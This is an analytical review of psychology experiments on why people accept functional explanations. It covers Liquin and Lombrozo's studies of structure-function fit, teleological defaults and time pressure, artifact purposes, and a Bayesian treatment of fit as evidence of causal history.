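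The 141 adults in this experiment rated the fit of dorastic mintels without apparent difficulty. Their ratings accounted for 11% of the variance in which explanation they preferred, about half as much as with real features. Fit again completely dominated all five other predictors, and did so in 71% to 89% of bootstrap samples, depending on the predictor. The other ratings together now accounted for only 3% of the variance in fit ratings.

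It is surprising that people can rate how well dorastic mintels suit camouflage, and more surprising that these ratings predict anything. To investigate, Liquin and Lombrozo randomly shuffled the fit ratings within each combination of feature and function. For example, each person who had rated thick fur for keeping warm was assigned someone else's rating of the same pair. They then checked whether the shuffled ratings still predicted people's preferences, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. If people broadly agree about fit, another person's rating should be a reasonable substitute for one's own.

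With the real features of Experiment 3, shuffling reduced the correlation between fit and preference from 0.48 to an average of 0.28. The correlation disappeared with the nonsense features of Experiment 4, falling from 0.31 to −0.02. People in Experiment 3 were responding to something about fur and warmth that others could see as well, whereas in Experiment 4 each person's ratings were related only to that person's own preferences.

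Liquin and Lombrozo conclude that people filled in the missing features in their own ways. One reader might take dorastic mintels to be a patterned skin, and another might picture something much less suited to hiding. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants what they had pictured. In another experiment they mention, with 178 people, those who felt more confident that they could guess an unspecified function had a slightly weaker preference for detail. This fits the idea that people were filling the gap with guesses, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

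Mentioning a function did not reliably weaken the preference for detail in Experiment 4. The two experiments ran at the same time, with random assignment between them, so Liquin and Lombrozo could compare them directly. The effect of functions did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.14), so the data don't show that people need a real form before a function can have this effect. Liquin and Lombrozo advise caution about treating the effect as present in one experiment and absent in the other.

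### What participants already knew

Every explanation in Experiments 1 to 4 attributed the feature to natural selection. Even the shortest explanation with a function, that yugrens have large paws because of natural selection and that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground, provides a consequence etiology. It meets Lombrozo and Carey's requirements for a teleological explanation, since the function played a causal role through a familiar, general process. These experiments therefore can't show that people will accept a teleological explanation that gives no causal history. Someone who thinks a suitable history is essential could agree with all the results and add that, among explanations with such a history, people prefer the ones with good fit.

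Liquin and Lombrozo used this design for practical reasons: natural selection is well known, and they could describe it briefly or at length. They excluded 125 people who did not believe that natural selection explains the origin of non-human living things, since these people were unlikely to find the explanations satisfying. They excluded another 316 for failing attention checks. The remaining 681 were given a causal history that they were prepared to believe. The supplementary experiment with the YN5 gene is a partial exception because its mechanisms did not include natural selection, but everyone in it still read a causal account of how the feature arises.

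Participants were also told to assume that the explanations were true. They judged how satisfying an explanation was, or which of two was more satisfying, not whether to believe it. A reader could take the experimenters' word that yugrens have large paws for detecting predators and still find that explanation unsatisfying.

The evidence about fit is mostly correlational. People rated fit after they had compared the explanations, so someone who liked an explanation for another reason may have rated its fit higher as a result. Experiment 3 could have provided a more direct test, because people were randomly assigned to read functions with high or low fit. But Liquin and Lombrozo pooled those groups and analysed the ratings instead.

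The shuffled ratings partly make up for this. Once a person has somebody else's rating, any remaining link between fit and preference must come from the features and functions themselves, which Liquin and Lombrozo had assigned at random, and not from one reader's generosity towards an explanation they liked. The high-fit and low-fit functions may still have differed in other ways, though. For instance, swimming in a strong current may strike people as less worthwhile for a pomah than defending itself. To find out whether fit can make people accept an explanation when the history is wrong, Liquin and Lombrozo needed false explanations, which they used in their fifth experiment.

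## Fit and the acceptance of false functional explanations

Trees give off oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, and would do so even if nothing breathed it. Many adults wrongly agree that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. If fit affects what people believe, and not only how much they like an explanation that an experimenter has told them is true, they should accept false explanations like this one more often when they think the structure fits the function well.

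Psychologists had recorded many cases of people accepting false functional explanations before anyone measured fit. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists, undergraduates and members of the public to judge one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some participants had 3.2 seconds per sentence and others had no time limit. The unwarranted explanations included the claim that germs mutate in order to become drug resistant. The study also included control sentences with uncontroversial answers to check whether participants were paying attention.

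Members of the public accepted 47% of the unwarranted explanations. The scientists accepted fewer, but like everyone else they accepted more under time pressure, which raised acceptance by 14 percentage points and errors on control sentences by only 3. Humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so length of education seems to matter more than scientific training.

*Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2020) reviews similar results from other groups. When rushed, undergraduates were more likely to accept that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life, but no more likely to accept that hills form because floodwater freezes. Chinese adults, who tend not to be religious, also accepted more unwarranted explanations under time pressure.

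### Purpose as a default

Kelemen (2012), in *Teleological minds*, traces the acceptance of false functional explanations to early intuitions about intention and design. Children learn early that people act for reasons and make objects for a purpose, and they extend this way of thinking to clouds, rocks and mountains. Schooling gives them other explanations, but the earlier way of thinking remains a default that adults fall back on when they lack the time or knowledge to resist it.

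Some of the evidence for a teleological default doesn't depend on time pressure. In Romania, Romani adults with less schooling were more likely to accept, for example, that sand is grainy so that the wind won't scatter it. People with Alzheimer's disease, who lose access to much of what they once learned, are more likely than other older adults to think that rain exists so that plants and animals have water. Zemla, Steiner and Sloman found in *Analytical Thinking Predicts Less Teleological Reasoning and Religious Belief* that intuitive thinkers accept more unwarranted explanations than analytical thinkers do.

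A default by itself doesn't explain why people are so selective about which functional explanations they accept. Adults quickly reject the claim that animals grow ears because they need to smell things, even though it gives a body part a purpose. Liquin and Lombrozo attribute this to the obvious fact that ears are no good for smelling.

Kelemen had considered a rather similar idea as an alternative to the design account. Perhaps people have a simple mechanism that detects when an object serves somebody's goal and automatically treats the object as being for that goal. As with a judgment of fit, people would not need to know where the object came from.

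### Adding fit to the experiment

In Experiment 5, Liquin and Lombrozo borrowed the true-or-false task and added ratings of fit. They showed 171 American adults 100 sentences, one at a time. Thirty were unwarranted teleological explanations, 14 about living things and 16 about non-living things. The other 70 were controls, a mix of true and false explanations, some teleological and some mechanistic. Seventy-seven people had 4.2 seconds for each sentence, a second longer than in the earlier study in case online participants read more slowly. The other 94 had no time limit. Afterwards, everyone rated fit for the 30 unwarranted explanations. For example, they rated how well the Earth's ozone layer fits the function of protecting the Earth from UV light.

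On average, people accepted 52% of the unwarranted explanations. In both groups, the better someone thought the fit was, the more likely they were to have called the explanation true. The relationship was about as strong for non-living things as for living ones (p = 0.20 for the difference). The sentences gave no indication of a suitable history, unlike the stories about yugrens, in which natural selection provided one.

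Liquin and Lombrozo used a logistic model, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no answers. The coefficient for fit, b, was 0.72 without a time limit and 0.49 with one. They describe these as increases of 206% and 163% in the probability of accepting an explanation for each extra point of fit. This description can't be literally right, since a 206% increase on a 50% chance would be a 153% chance.

What the model multiplies is the odds, meaning the chance of accepting an explanation divided by the chance of rejecting it. The multiplier is e^b:

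- Without a time limit, e^0.72 ≈ 2.05.
- With a time limit, e^0.49 ≈ 1.63.

The published percentages are these odds ratios multiplied by a hundred, apart from rounding. If someone has a 50% chance of accepting an explanation, the odds are 1. One more point of fit raises them to 2.05 without a time limit, and 2.05 / (1 + 2.05) is a 67% chance. With a time limit the odds become 1.63, and 1.63 / (1 + 1.63) is 62%. The change in percentage points is smaller when the chance is already close to 0 or 100%:

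| Chance of accepting | After one more point of fit, no time limit | After one more point of fit, 4.2-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 67% | 62% |
| 80% | 89% | 87% |

These are still large effects. People rated fit from 1 to 7, and each additional point multiplies the odds of acceptance again, so a three-point difference raises a 50% chance to 90% without a time limit and to 81% with one.

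### Why fit mattered less in a hurry

Liquin and Lombrozo found that fit mattered significantly less to people who had to answer quickly than to those who did not (p < 0.001). This is the opposite of what we would expect if people start from an impression of fit and then correct it with what they know about causes. Judging fit may take some effort, or people in a hurry may answer more erratically, which would weaken the link between their answers and anything else. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore warn against rejecting the idea of fit as a quick first impression on this evidence alone.

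By a rough calculation, erratic answers could account for nearly all of the difference. People got 10% of the control sentences wrong without a time limit and 20% wrong with one. If a quarter of the hurried answers were random guesses, half of them wrong, that would produce the extra errors, because three quarters of 10% plus a quarter of 50% is 20%. For an explanation with a 50% chance of acceptance, the same guessing would cut the effect of a point of fit from 17 percentage points to about 13. The actual effect under time pressure was 12 points.

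### What the ratings measured

As in Experiment 3, people rated fit last, so their verdicts on the explanations may have influenced their ratings. Liquin and Lombrozo reply that the rating question didn't specify what was supposed to explain what. People rated the fit between particle collisions and producing chemical reactions 5.97 out of 7 on average, although it is false that particles collide in order to produce reactions. This example would be stronger if there were also evidence that most people rejected the explanation. A better reply is that time pressure made people accept more explanations but left their ratings of fit unchanged (p = 0.99). If the ratings followed from the verdicts, they should have gone up too. But people rated fit without time pressure, and some may have reconsidered their verdicts by then.

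The statistical model helps with part of this problem. It gives each person a separate baseline, so the result can't be due mainly to people who say yes to everything and also rate everything highly. But it also gives each explanation a baseline, so the coefficients mostly reflect disagreements about the same explanation. Someone who thinks that the ozone layer suits its supposed function unusually well is more likely than other people to accept that the layer exists for that function. We would expect this whether fit influenced the verdict or the verdict influenced the rating. Shuffling the ratings between people, as in Experiment 3, would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Liquin and Lombrozo do not report doing so here.

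The ratings may also have captured something broader than fit. A collision has no form the way a paw or a finger does, so people who gave it a high rating were perhaps just saying that collisions are good at causing reactions. The ozone layer blocks UV light, and anyone who knows this has a reason to give it a high rating without considering its structure. Experiment 5 extends the results to false explanations, but because it had no ratings of rival cues, such as how valuable the effect is or whether it really occurs, it is weaker evidence than Experiment 3 that fit in particular is responsible. The similar results for living and non-living things need the same caution, since people may not have been rating quite the same thing in both.

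### Whether hurry reveals a default

In Experiment 5, consistent with the earlier studies, time pressure raised the odds of accepting an unwarranted explanation by a factor of 1.67 (b = 0.51), which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. If people accepted such explanations by default, time pressure should affect them more than control sentences, but Liquin and Lombrozo found no sign that it did (p = 0.76). They suggest that their participants had too little practice, or that online workers hurry even without a time limit. They note that Kelemen and colleagues excluded people who got more than a fifth of the control sentences wrong, which would have kept errors on those sentences low.

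Roberts, Handley and Polito, in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, examined the problem directly. They gave similar sentences to 273 people online and then to 250 Australian students, with either no limit or 3.2 seconds per sentence. After excluding inattentive or slow participants, they obtained these average error rates:

| Error | Online, no limit | Online, 3.2 seconds | Students, no limit | Students, 3.2 seconds |
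|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an unwarranted teleological explanation | 38% | 55% | 39% | 60% |
| Accepting a false control sentence | 5% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| Rejecting a true control sentence | 5% | 10% | 9% | 11% |

In percentage points, time pressure increased errors most on the unwarranted explanations. But people's answers to the controls varied much less, and relative to that variation the effect on false controls was larger. It was also larger in terms of odds. Among the online participants, time pressure roughly doubled the odds of accepting an unwarranted explanation and tripled the odds of accepting a false control. Roberts and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes people more willing to accept false statements in general. They argue that its effect isn't good evidence of hidden beliefs about purposes in nature, unless it is also evidence of a hidden belief that people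 smoke in order to get lung cancer.

Their conclusion depends on how one measures the effect, and percentage points aren't obviously the wrong choice. But it does explain one detail in Experiment 5. Random guessing can explain why fit mattered less under time pressure, but not why people accepted more unwarranted explanations, because they already accepted about half. A tendency to say "true" under time pressure would explain the increase.

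Roberts and colleagues also measured how long people took to respond when they had no time limit. If people accept unwarranted explanations by default, rejecting one should take longer than accepting one, because they have to suppress their first reaction. Online participants took 4.5 seconds on average to reject one and 4.4 seconds to accept one. The students took 4.8 and 4.9 seconds, respectively. The times remained similar when the analysis included only explanations that about half of people accepted. This is evidence against a default that people must override, and equally against the view that good fit leads people to accept an explanation quickly before their knowledge corrects them. Both views could still be right if people can think of the right explanation as quickly as the wrong one.

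A newer experiment suggests that people's standards for these explanations are easy to change. In *Means to an end* (2025), researchers at Northeastern University had some students read about appropriate and inappropriate uses of teleology and then come up with teleological explanations of their own. Those students later accepted an average of 4.66 of nine unwarranted explanations, compared with 5.55 in a control group, although the researchers had expected the exercise to encourage teleological thinking. The reading may have prompted students to ask whether a purpose was the right sort of explanation, in which case they considered more than fit.

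### Belief in Nature and in God

Liquin and Lombrozo also tested whether education and five religious or scientific beliefs predicted acceptance of the unwarranted explanations. After correcting for six tests, they found that two beliefs did: that "Nature is a powerful being" (b = 0.41) and that God designed the properties and traits of living organisms (b = 0.19). Each step up the agreement scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.51 for the first belief and 1.21 for the second, which would raise a 50% chance to 60% and 55%, respectively.

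Kelemen would expect these results. Someone who believes that God designed living things can reasonably think that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Fit predicts the results less directly, because a tree supplies oxygen equally well whatever a person believes. Believers may notice good fit more readily, but Liquin and Lombrozo tested each belief in a separate model that did not include fit, so their analysis can't show whether they do.

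People can see nature as an agent and still accept evolution. Kelemen reports that 81 undergraduates showed average agreement of 73% with the statement about Nature being powerful and 59% with "I believe Earth is driven to preserve living things", but above 80% with natural selection as the origin of species, including humans. Students who saw the Earth as an agent tended to do worse on a test about natural selection (r = 0.45). In related work by Kelemen's group, this view of the Earth strongly predicted acceptance of unwarranted explanations, while belief in God did not.

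Other measures of a tendency to see intentions have given weaker results. Roberts and colleagues asked people about experiences such as feeling that the sea can be angry. Those who reported more of these experiences accepted slightly more unwarranted explanations (correlations of 0.18 and 0.19). Belief in God correlated with acceptance at 0.21 in the online group, but not reliably among the students. The students in *Means to an end* also took a test of how well they could work out what other people believe, and their scores were unrelated to how many unwarranted explanations they accepted. That is only weak evidence against Kelemen, since a person can be good at understanding minds without seeing them everywhere.

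The coefficients of 0.41 for Nature and 0.72 for fit can't show which influence is stronger, because the two scales measure different things and a step on one is not equivalent to a step on the other. Belief about Nature and fit also explain different kinds of variation. A person's belief about Nature stays the same from one sentence to the next, so it can help explain why that person accepts more of these explanations than somebody else does. Fit can explain why the same person accepts one about the ozone layer and rejects another about particles, which belief about Nature can't do on its own.

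Neither good fit nor a preference for explanations that cite a purpose explains why people reject Pangloss's claim about noses. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, used "Noses exist in order to support glasses" as a control sentence, assuming that practically everyone would call it false. Only four of their 306 British participants got more than a fifth of the controls wrong. They used the claim that earthworms tunnel in order to aerate the soil as a test sentence, because people often accept explanations of that kind. Both claims describe a good fit, but everybody knows that noses came before glasses, while far fewer people know why earthworms dig.

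## Whether fit replaces causal history or is evidence of it

Someone who agrees that earthworms tunnel in order to aerate the soil has probably noticed how well tunnels let air into it. This person might have used that observation in at least three ways.

Good fit could lead someone to accept that worms dig in order to aerate the soil in three ways. On the evidence reading, they take the good fit as a sign that aeration helped bring the digging about, and accept the explanation because of that belief about history. On the shortcut reading, the good fit leads them to accept the explanation without considering history, though they might well agree, if asked, that the explanation is false unless aeration helped bring the digging about. On the quality reading, they haven't skipped a step by leaving history out, because good fit is itself what people mean by a good functional explanation.

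All three readings imply that people will accept more explanations when they see a better fit. They differ on what happens when someone who accepts that worms tunnel to aerate the soil learns that worms dig to find food and get out of the sun. On the evidence reading, the person should drop the explanation because they now have better evidence about the history. On the shortcut reading, they will probably drop it too, since they no longer need a shortcut. On the quality reading, they should still think it a good explanation, because tunnels still aerate the soil just as well.

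Liquin and Lombrozo come closest to treating fit as evidence of causal history. They call good fit provisional evidence that a teleological explanation is warranted, and say that working out the actual causal history would be more thorough but is rarely possible for people. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, say more directly that people can seldom observe whether a function played a causal role but can infer it from fit.

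Liquin and Lombrozo also think that fit affects both how good an explanation seems and whether people think it is warranted, so their view includes part of the quality reading. They leave open whether fit is a heuristic, meaning an easier but less accurate method that people use instead of a harder one. They claim that fit is a defeasible cue, but they don't commit to an account of how people get from noticing the cue to accepting the explanation.

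### The argument that people go by fit

The case for saying that people rely on fit and ignore history has three premises:

1. People judge many functional explanations without being told how the thing came about.
2. The better they think the fit is, the more likely they are to accept the explanation, even when it is false.
3. Judging fit requires no belief about history.

The first premise is questionable because people can have beliefs about a thing's history without being told it. Lombrozo and Carey note that people can guess the history from the kind of thing it is. They cite a study in which Kelemen and DiYanni asked children whether someone or something was responsible for various objects and events or whether they "just happened". Children tended to accept teleological explanations for the items they thought had a creator. Perhaps, then, children have the same standards as adults but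 different beliefs about where things come from.

Lombrozo and Carey also consider that children's standards may differ from adults'. Some studies of artifacts suggest that until about age five, children don't think a thing's history matters to its function. In that case, the quality reading could be true of young children but not of adults.

The link between purposes and creators could also arise in the opposite order. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* describes a student who notices that a structure performs a function, concludes that it exists to perform it, and only then adds that a designer intended it to. Because this belief about the structure's history forms after the student has accepted the explanation, it can't be the reason for accepting it.

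The second premise rests on a correlation, which might exist because accepting an explanation makes people rate its fit more highly. The third premise seems largely true, since people can tell that a feather would make a poor paperweight without knowing where feathers come from. *Assessing the Causal Structure of Function* likewise reports that the function people see in an object depends most directly on its physical structure and what someone does with it, and less directly on its design history.

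But even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that people ignore causal history. Someone can see smoke before having any belief about a fire, and then infer that there is one. People may likewise infer a causal history from fit.

### The argument from accidents

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A feature that came about by accident can suit a function just as well as one that somebody designed for it.
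2. People nevertheless accept the explanation far less often when they read that the feature was an accident (17% of the time in Lombrozo and Carey's stories, against 86% for design).
3. If people went only by fit, they would accept it equally often.

It follows that people don't rely only on fit. Someone might still question the first premise for Lombrozo and Carey's stories, since nobody asked participants whether Sally's caves seemed equally suited to echoing in each version.

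Joo and colleagues made a better controlled comparison, using artifacts that could easily have been made for either of two purposes, such as metal tubes that would work as straws or as wind chimes. Some participants read that the tubes were made as straws and that the town later turned them all into wind chimes. Others read the reverse. Some participants in each group then rated how much they agreed with an explanation, such as that the tubes are the way they are so that they can make music when the wind blows. Across all the artifacts, average agreement on a scale from 0 to 7 was 4.92 when the explanation gave the original purpose and 3.09 when it gave the new one. The tubes and the purpose were the same in both cases, so fit can't account for the difference. But 3.09 isn't far below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so some people apparently had some sympathy for an explanation that the story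 had ruled out.

In these experiments the researchers supplied the functional explanation, but Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo let people write their own. They showed 197 adults four invented kinds of animal, each varying in one feature, such as its number of spots, and told them which version was most common. Half read that the animals lived undisturbed in their natural habitat. The other half read that the animals had been bred in captivity and that the current mix of versions resulted from temporary accidents. The first group mentioned a function, such as camouflage, in 78% of their explanations, and the second group in 11%.

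The second group had been given another explanation, such as a broken egg incubator, and many of them simply repeated it, which may exaggerate the difference. The first group's answers still suggest that people bring assumptions about history even to animals they have never heard of, because the description of the animals' habitat did not mention natural selection or any function.

The accident cases count against the quality reading, as does the widespread rejection of Pangloss's claim about noses. They count much less against the shortcut reading, because people who have just read how a cave came to be large don't need a shortcut. They may still use one when they haven't been told how something came about.

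The quality reading also has a more modest version, in which history determines whether people accept a functional explanation at all and fit determines how good they think it is. Liquin and Lombrozo's third experiment gives this version some support. Participants were given a suitable history and told to assume it was true, so they didn't need to infer one from fit. They still tended to prefer the explanations whose fit they rated more highly, which shouldn't have happened if fit were useful only as evidence about history.

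A defender of the evidence reading can reply that people don't always believe what an experimenter tells them to assume. Someone who reads that yugrens evolved large paws for detecting predators may still doubt it, and report that doubt as dissatisfaction with the explanation. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody asked participants whether they believed what they had read.

### How much good fit should change a belief

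Bayes' rule says how strongly a person should believe something after getting new evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the function helped bring the feature about, and let the alternative be that the two match by chance. Then

P(H | good fit) = P(good fit | H) × P(H) / [P(good fit | H) × P(H) + P(good fit | chance) × P(chance)]

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that good fit has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.05 if the match is a matter of chance. Someone who starts out thinking that H is as likely as not should end up with a probability of (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), which is about 0.94. The result depends heavily on where the person starts:

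| What the person is judging | Probability of H at first | After seeing good fit | After seeing poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an unfamiliar animal | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| The shape of a rock | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| A feature that, according to the story, was an accident | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |

The last row shows that the accident cases don't count against the evidence reading. Someone who is nearly certain that Sally enlarged her caves by mistake should remain nearly certain, no matter how well large caves echo. A person can therefore rely heavily on fit in ordinary life and ignore it here while reasoning the same way in both cases.

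The middle row is harder to reconcile with people's judgments. With these numbers, even excellent fit leaves a purpose for the rock's shape unlikely, at 0.25. Yet participants in Liquin and Lombrozo's fifth experiment accepted about half of the unwarranted explanations they saw, and more than half of those explanations were about non-living things. To raise a probability of 0.02 above 0.5, good fit would have to be more than 49 times as likely under H as by chance, and here it is only 16 times as likely. People may think chance matches are much rarer than I have supposed, they may start with a higher probability because they see nature as a kind of agent, or they may not be reasoning about history at all.

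Under Bayes' rule, good fit also multiplies the odds of H by the same amount (16 in this example) whatever odds a person starts with. This agrees with the finding that fit was related to acceptance about as strongly for non-living things as for living ones, since the statistical model measured the relationship in odds. But the shortcut reading gives no reason to expect a difference between living and non-living things either.

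### When people fitted the use to the thing

Fit can have an explanation other than H or chance. A nose suits spectacles because people designed spectacles around noses, and more generally, people choose uses that a thing already suits.

Suppose a walker finds a stone in a mountain hut with a smooth hollow in the top, which the hut's owners use as a salt dish. A mason may have carved the hollow to hold salt. Or the owners may have picked up a stone that already had a hollow and put salt in it. Or they may have used the stone without caring about its shape, in which case the good fit is luck. Let the walker give these possibilities probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Good fit is equally likely in the first two cases, so each gets 0.8, while luck gets 0.05 as before:

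| How the stone came to suit salt | Probability at first | Multiplied by the probability of good fit | After seeing good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mason carved the hollow for salt | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| The owners chose a hollow stone | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Luck | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The good fit all but rules out luck, but a carved stone and a found stone remain as likely as each other, as they were before. A better fit wouldn't help if a mason and an owner who chose carefully were equally likely to produce it. The walker needs other evidence, such as chisel marks or a photograph of the stone from before anyone lived there. With noses and spectacles, knowing which came first is enough.

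Even children can do something similar. *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* reports an experiment in which 52 children aged seven to nine judged whether one designer had copied another. Identical designs suggested copying to the children, but less so when the design was efficient, since two people who want the same result may both find the best way to get it. The children were using an object's form as evidence of its history and taking a rival explanation into account. However, they had been asked about copying, so this doesn't show that people think about history unprompted.

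### What time pressure can show about shortcuts

In Liquin and Lombrozo's fifth experiment, fit predicted people's answers less strongly under time pressure. If fit is a shortcut, one might expect the opposite, with people relying on it most when they are in a hurry.

This is weak evidence against one kind of shortcut, where people have the relevant facts in memory but use fit to avoid the effort of retrieving them. It is weak because erratic answers could account for nearly all of the difference.

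The result hardly bears on another kind of shortcut, in which people rely on fit because they don't know the causal history. Someone who has never learned why there is an ozone layer won't work it out by thinking for another ten seconds. They may well use the time to consider more carefully how well suited the layer is to blocking UV light, in which case fit would matter more without a time limit.

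The result doesn't support the evidence reading much either. If people infer a history from the fit, a time limit might cut that inference short and so make fit matter less. But we would also expect fit to matter less if people answered erratically.

A better test of whether people use fit as a shortcut when they don't know the causal history would compare people who know it with people who don't. For example, researchers could find out which participants know why worms dig, and check whether fit still predicts those participants' answers about worms. Liquin and Lombrozo suspect that people reject well-fitting explanations when they know the true cause, but they leave this for later research.

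### Accepting first and rating fit afterwards

All three readings assume that people accept an explanation because they see a good fit. Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that people might instead rate the fit highly because they have already accepted the explanation. If so, the ratings don't support any of the readings.

Liquin and Lombrozo give the example of particle collisions, which people rated as a good fit although the explanation is false. This is inconclusive without evidence that people rejected the explanation, since accepting it could have raised their ratings. The nose would have been a better test. Liquin and Lombrozo expect that people would rate it as a good fit for holding up glasses, but they didn't ask. Nearly everyone rejects the explanation that noses exist to hold up glasses, so a high rating could hardly result from accepting it.

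They also argue that judgments of fit are too basic to be a by-product of judgments about explanations. A toddler who has seen round things roll several times when pushed or placed on a slope can learn that roundness is good for rolling. Children become sensitive to such relations while they are still learning to ask for and give explanations. Some crows and primates also choose suitable tools, though they never give verbal explanations.

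This shows that it is possible to judge fit without first judging an explanation, but not that the adults in the experiments did so. Most people can see at a glance how tall somebody is, but they might still overestimate the height of a person they admire. It is also unclear whether the animals are judging fit or just picking whatever is likely to work.

A third possibility is that a belief about history produces both answers. Somebody who is convinced that God made the ozone layer to protect life has a reason to accept the explanation and to think the layer well suited to its job. The belief about history would then lead to the impression of fit, rather than the other way round. The shuffled ratings from Experiment 3 are still the best evidence against this possibility, because one participant's religious beliefs can't affect another participant's rating. But participants in that experiment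 were comparing explanations they had been told were true, so the experiment can't settle how people decide whether to believe an explanation.

### An experiment to separate the readings

To separate the readings, researchers would have to vary history and fit independently and ask people what history they have in mind. They could use Liquin and Lombrozo's yugrens, whose large paws suit balancing on rocky ground much better than detecting predators. Some participants would read nothing about how the large paws arose. Others would read that large paws spread because they helped with the function in question. A third group would read that a fire swept through a valley where the small-pawed yugrens happened to live, and that large paws have since proved useful. A fourth group could read that yugrens already had large paws when they began using them for the function.

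Everyone would then say whether yugrens have large paws for that function, how satisfying they find this explanation, and how likely it is that the function helped to bring the large paws about. Half should answer the question about history first and half last, since the question itself might make people think about history, and since some people may decide on a purpose before they imagine a past. The readings make different predictions about whether people accept the explanation:

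| Reading | No history stated | Suitable history or accident stated | Belief about history when none is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fit matters a lot | Fit matters little | Rises with fit and accounts for acceptance |
| Shortcut | Fit matters a lot | Fit matters little | Need not rise with fit or account for acceptance |
| Quality | Fit matters a lot | Fit matters just as much | Makes no difference to acceptance |

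On the evidence reading, fit should matter little even when the stated history is suitable. With the numbers used earlier, someone who is 99.9% sure that the function shaped the paws should still be more than 99% sure after noticing a poor fit. The modest version of the quality reading also predicts that poor fit will have little effect on acceptance, but it predicts that people will find the explanation less satisfying.

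The evidence and shortcut readings differ only in the last column. An experiment that varied history and fit without measuring people's beliefs could refute the quality reading but could not distinguish between the other two.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Lombrozo and Carey varied history, and Liquin and Lombrozo varied fit, but neither study included a feature that came about by accident and also suits its function badly. We can't simply combine their results, because one experiment measured acceptance and the other measured which of two explanations people preferred. Joo and colleagues varied fit in artifacts whose useful properties were accidental, but they asked what the artifacts are for, not why they are the way they are.

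Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo came close to testing this in another study, with 200 adults. Participants learned that a version of a feature, such as having many spots, was the most useful one for an invented animal. Half read that the animal lived in its natural habitat, and the rest read that it had recently ended up somewhere very different, where the feature happened to be useful. When asked to pick the most typical animal, the natural-habitat group chose animals with more of the useful feature than the other group did. But the two groups made similar choices when they imagined the animals 100 generations later. Participants seem to have understood that a lucky benefit can shape a species given enough time. However, the researchers didn't ask them to explain the feature, and varied only whether it was useful, not how well its form suited the use.

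## Judging what a thing is for without explaining it

Someone who says an old dictionary is now for holding the door open makes no claim about how the dictionary came to exist. People might therefore judge what a thing is for using evidence other than the history and fit that seem to matter for explanations.

### One set of tubes, two questions

Joo and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment in their experiment with the metal tubes, which a town agreed to stop using as straws and use only as wind chimes. Some of the 800 participants judged an explanation of the tubes' features, and others judged a statement about their purpose, such as "The metal tubes are for making music when the wind blows." Each person rated only one purpose, either the original or the new one. The other stories were about blankets and towels, ice cube trays and organisers, and washboards and percussion instruments.

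| Average agreement (0 to 7) | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Why the things are the way they are | 4.92 | 3.09 |
| What the things are for | 3.88 | 4.36 |

The town's decision gave the tubes a new purpose without changing what explains their features. But the original purpose was ahead by 1.83 points as an explanation, while the new one was ahead by only 0.48 as a statement of what the tubes are for. Average agreement that the tubes are for their original purpose was still slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. Since nobody rated both purposes, many people may have thought the tubes were now for both.

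People may also say what a natural thing is for without explaining why it exists. Joo and colleagues point out that someone who says "That mountain is for grazing goats" need not hold a mystical belief about why the mountain exists, and may only be describing how local farmers use it.

### How a thing gets a new purpose

The town had changed both what people did with the tubes and what they thought the tubes should be used for. One could change without the other, since a town might agree that its wind chimes should become straws but leave them hanging in the garden. In Experiment 2, Joo and colleagues varied use and opinion separately, and asked 768 new participants only what the things were for. Participants' agreement with the new purpose averaged 4.18 when everybody in the town used the things that way and 2.96 when nobody did. It averaged 3.91 when everybody thought they should be used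 that way and 3.22 when nobody did. Neither effect depended on the other. Earlier studies had found that one person's unusual use of an object makes little difference, so it seems to matter that a whole community has changed.

People might have assumed that the town switched to wind chimes because the tubes worked better as chimes than as straws. Experiment 3, with another 768 people, therefore varied both how well the objects served the new function and whether the town had adopted it.

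| Average agreement that the things are for the new function (0 to 7) | Good at it | Bad at it |
|---|---|---|
| The town has adopted it | 4.00 | 2.92 |
| The town has not adopted it | 3.83 | 2.07 |

Whether the tubes made good music had a larger effect on people's judgments than whether anybody in the town used them as wind chimes. The town's use hardly mattered if the tubes made good music, but it mattered more if they made bad music, because people were then reluctant to call them wind chimes unless the town used them that way.

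However, a thing can keep an established purpose even when it fails to serve it. Korman and Khemlani, following Millikan, note that a car with a faulty engine is still for driving. In Experiment 3, things were only just acquiring their purposes, and success may matter more in such cases.

### Success with and without fit

Participants in Experiment 3 read that the tubes were good or bad at making music "because of their shapes and sizes". They therefore learned both how well the tubes performed the new function and whether their form suited it. A thing that does a job well usually has a suitable form.

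Joo and colleagues offer the dictionary as an exception, but whether it fits the function of holding a door open poorly depends on which features we count. The dictionary as a whole is a poor fit, because being a doorstop explains almost none of its features. But a doorstop mainly needs to be heavy, and a big dictionary is heavy. Liquin and Lombrozo asked about one feature at a time, such as a yugren's large paws. If they had asked how well a dictionary's weight suits holding a door open, people would probably have rated the fit highly.

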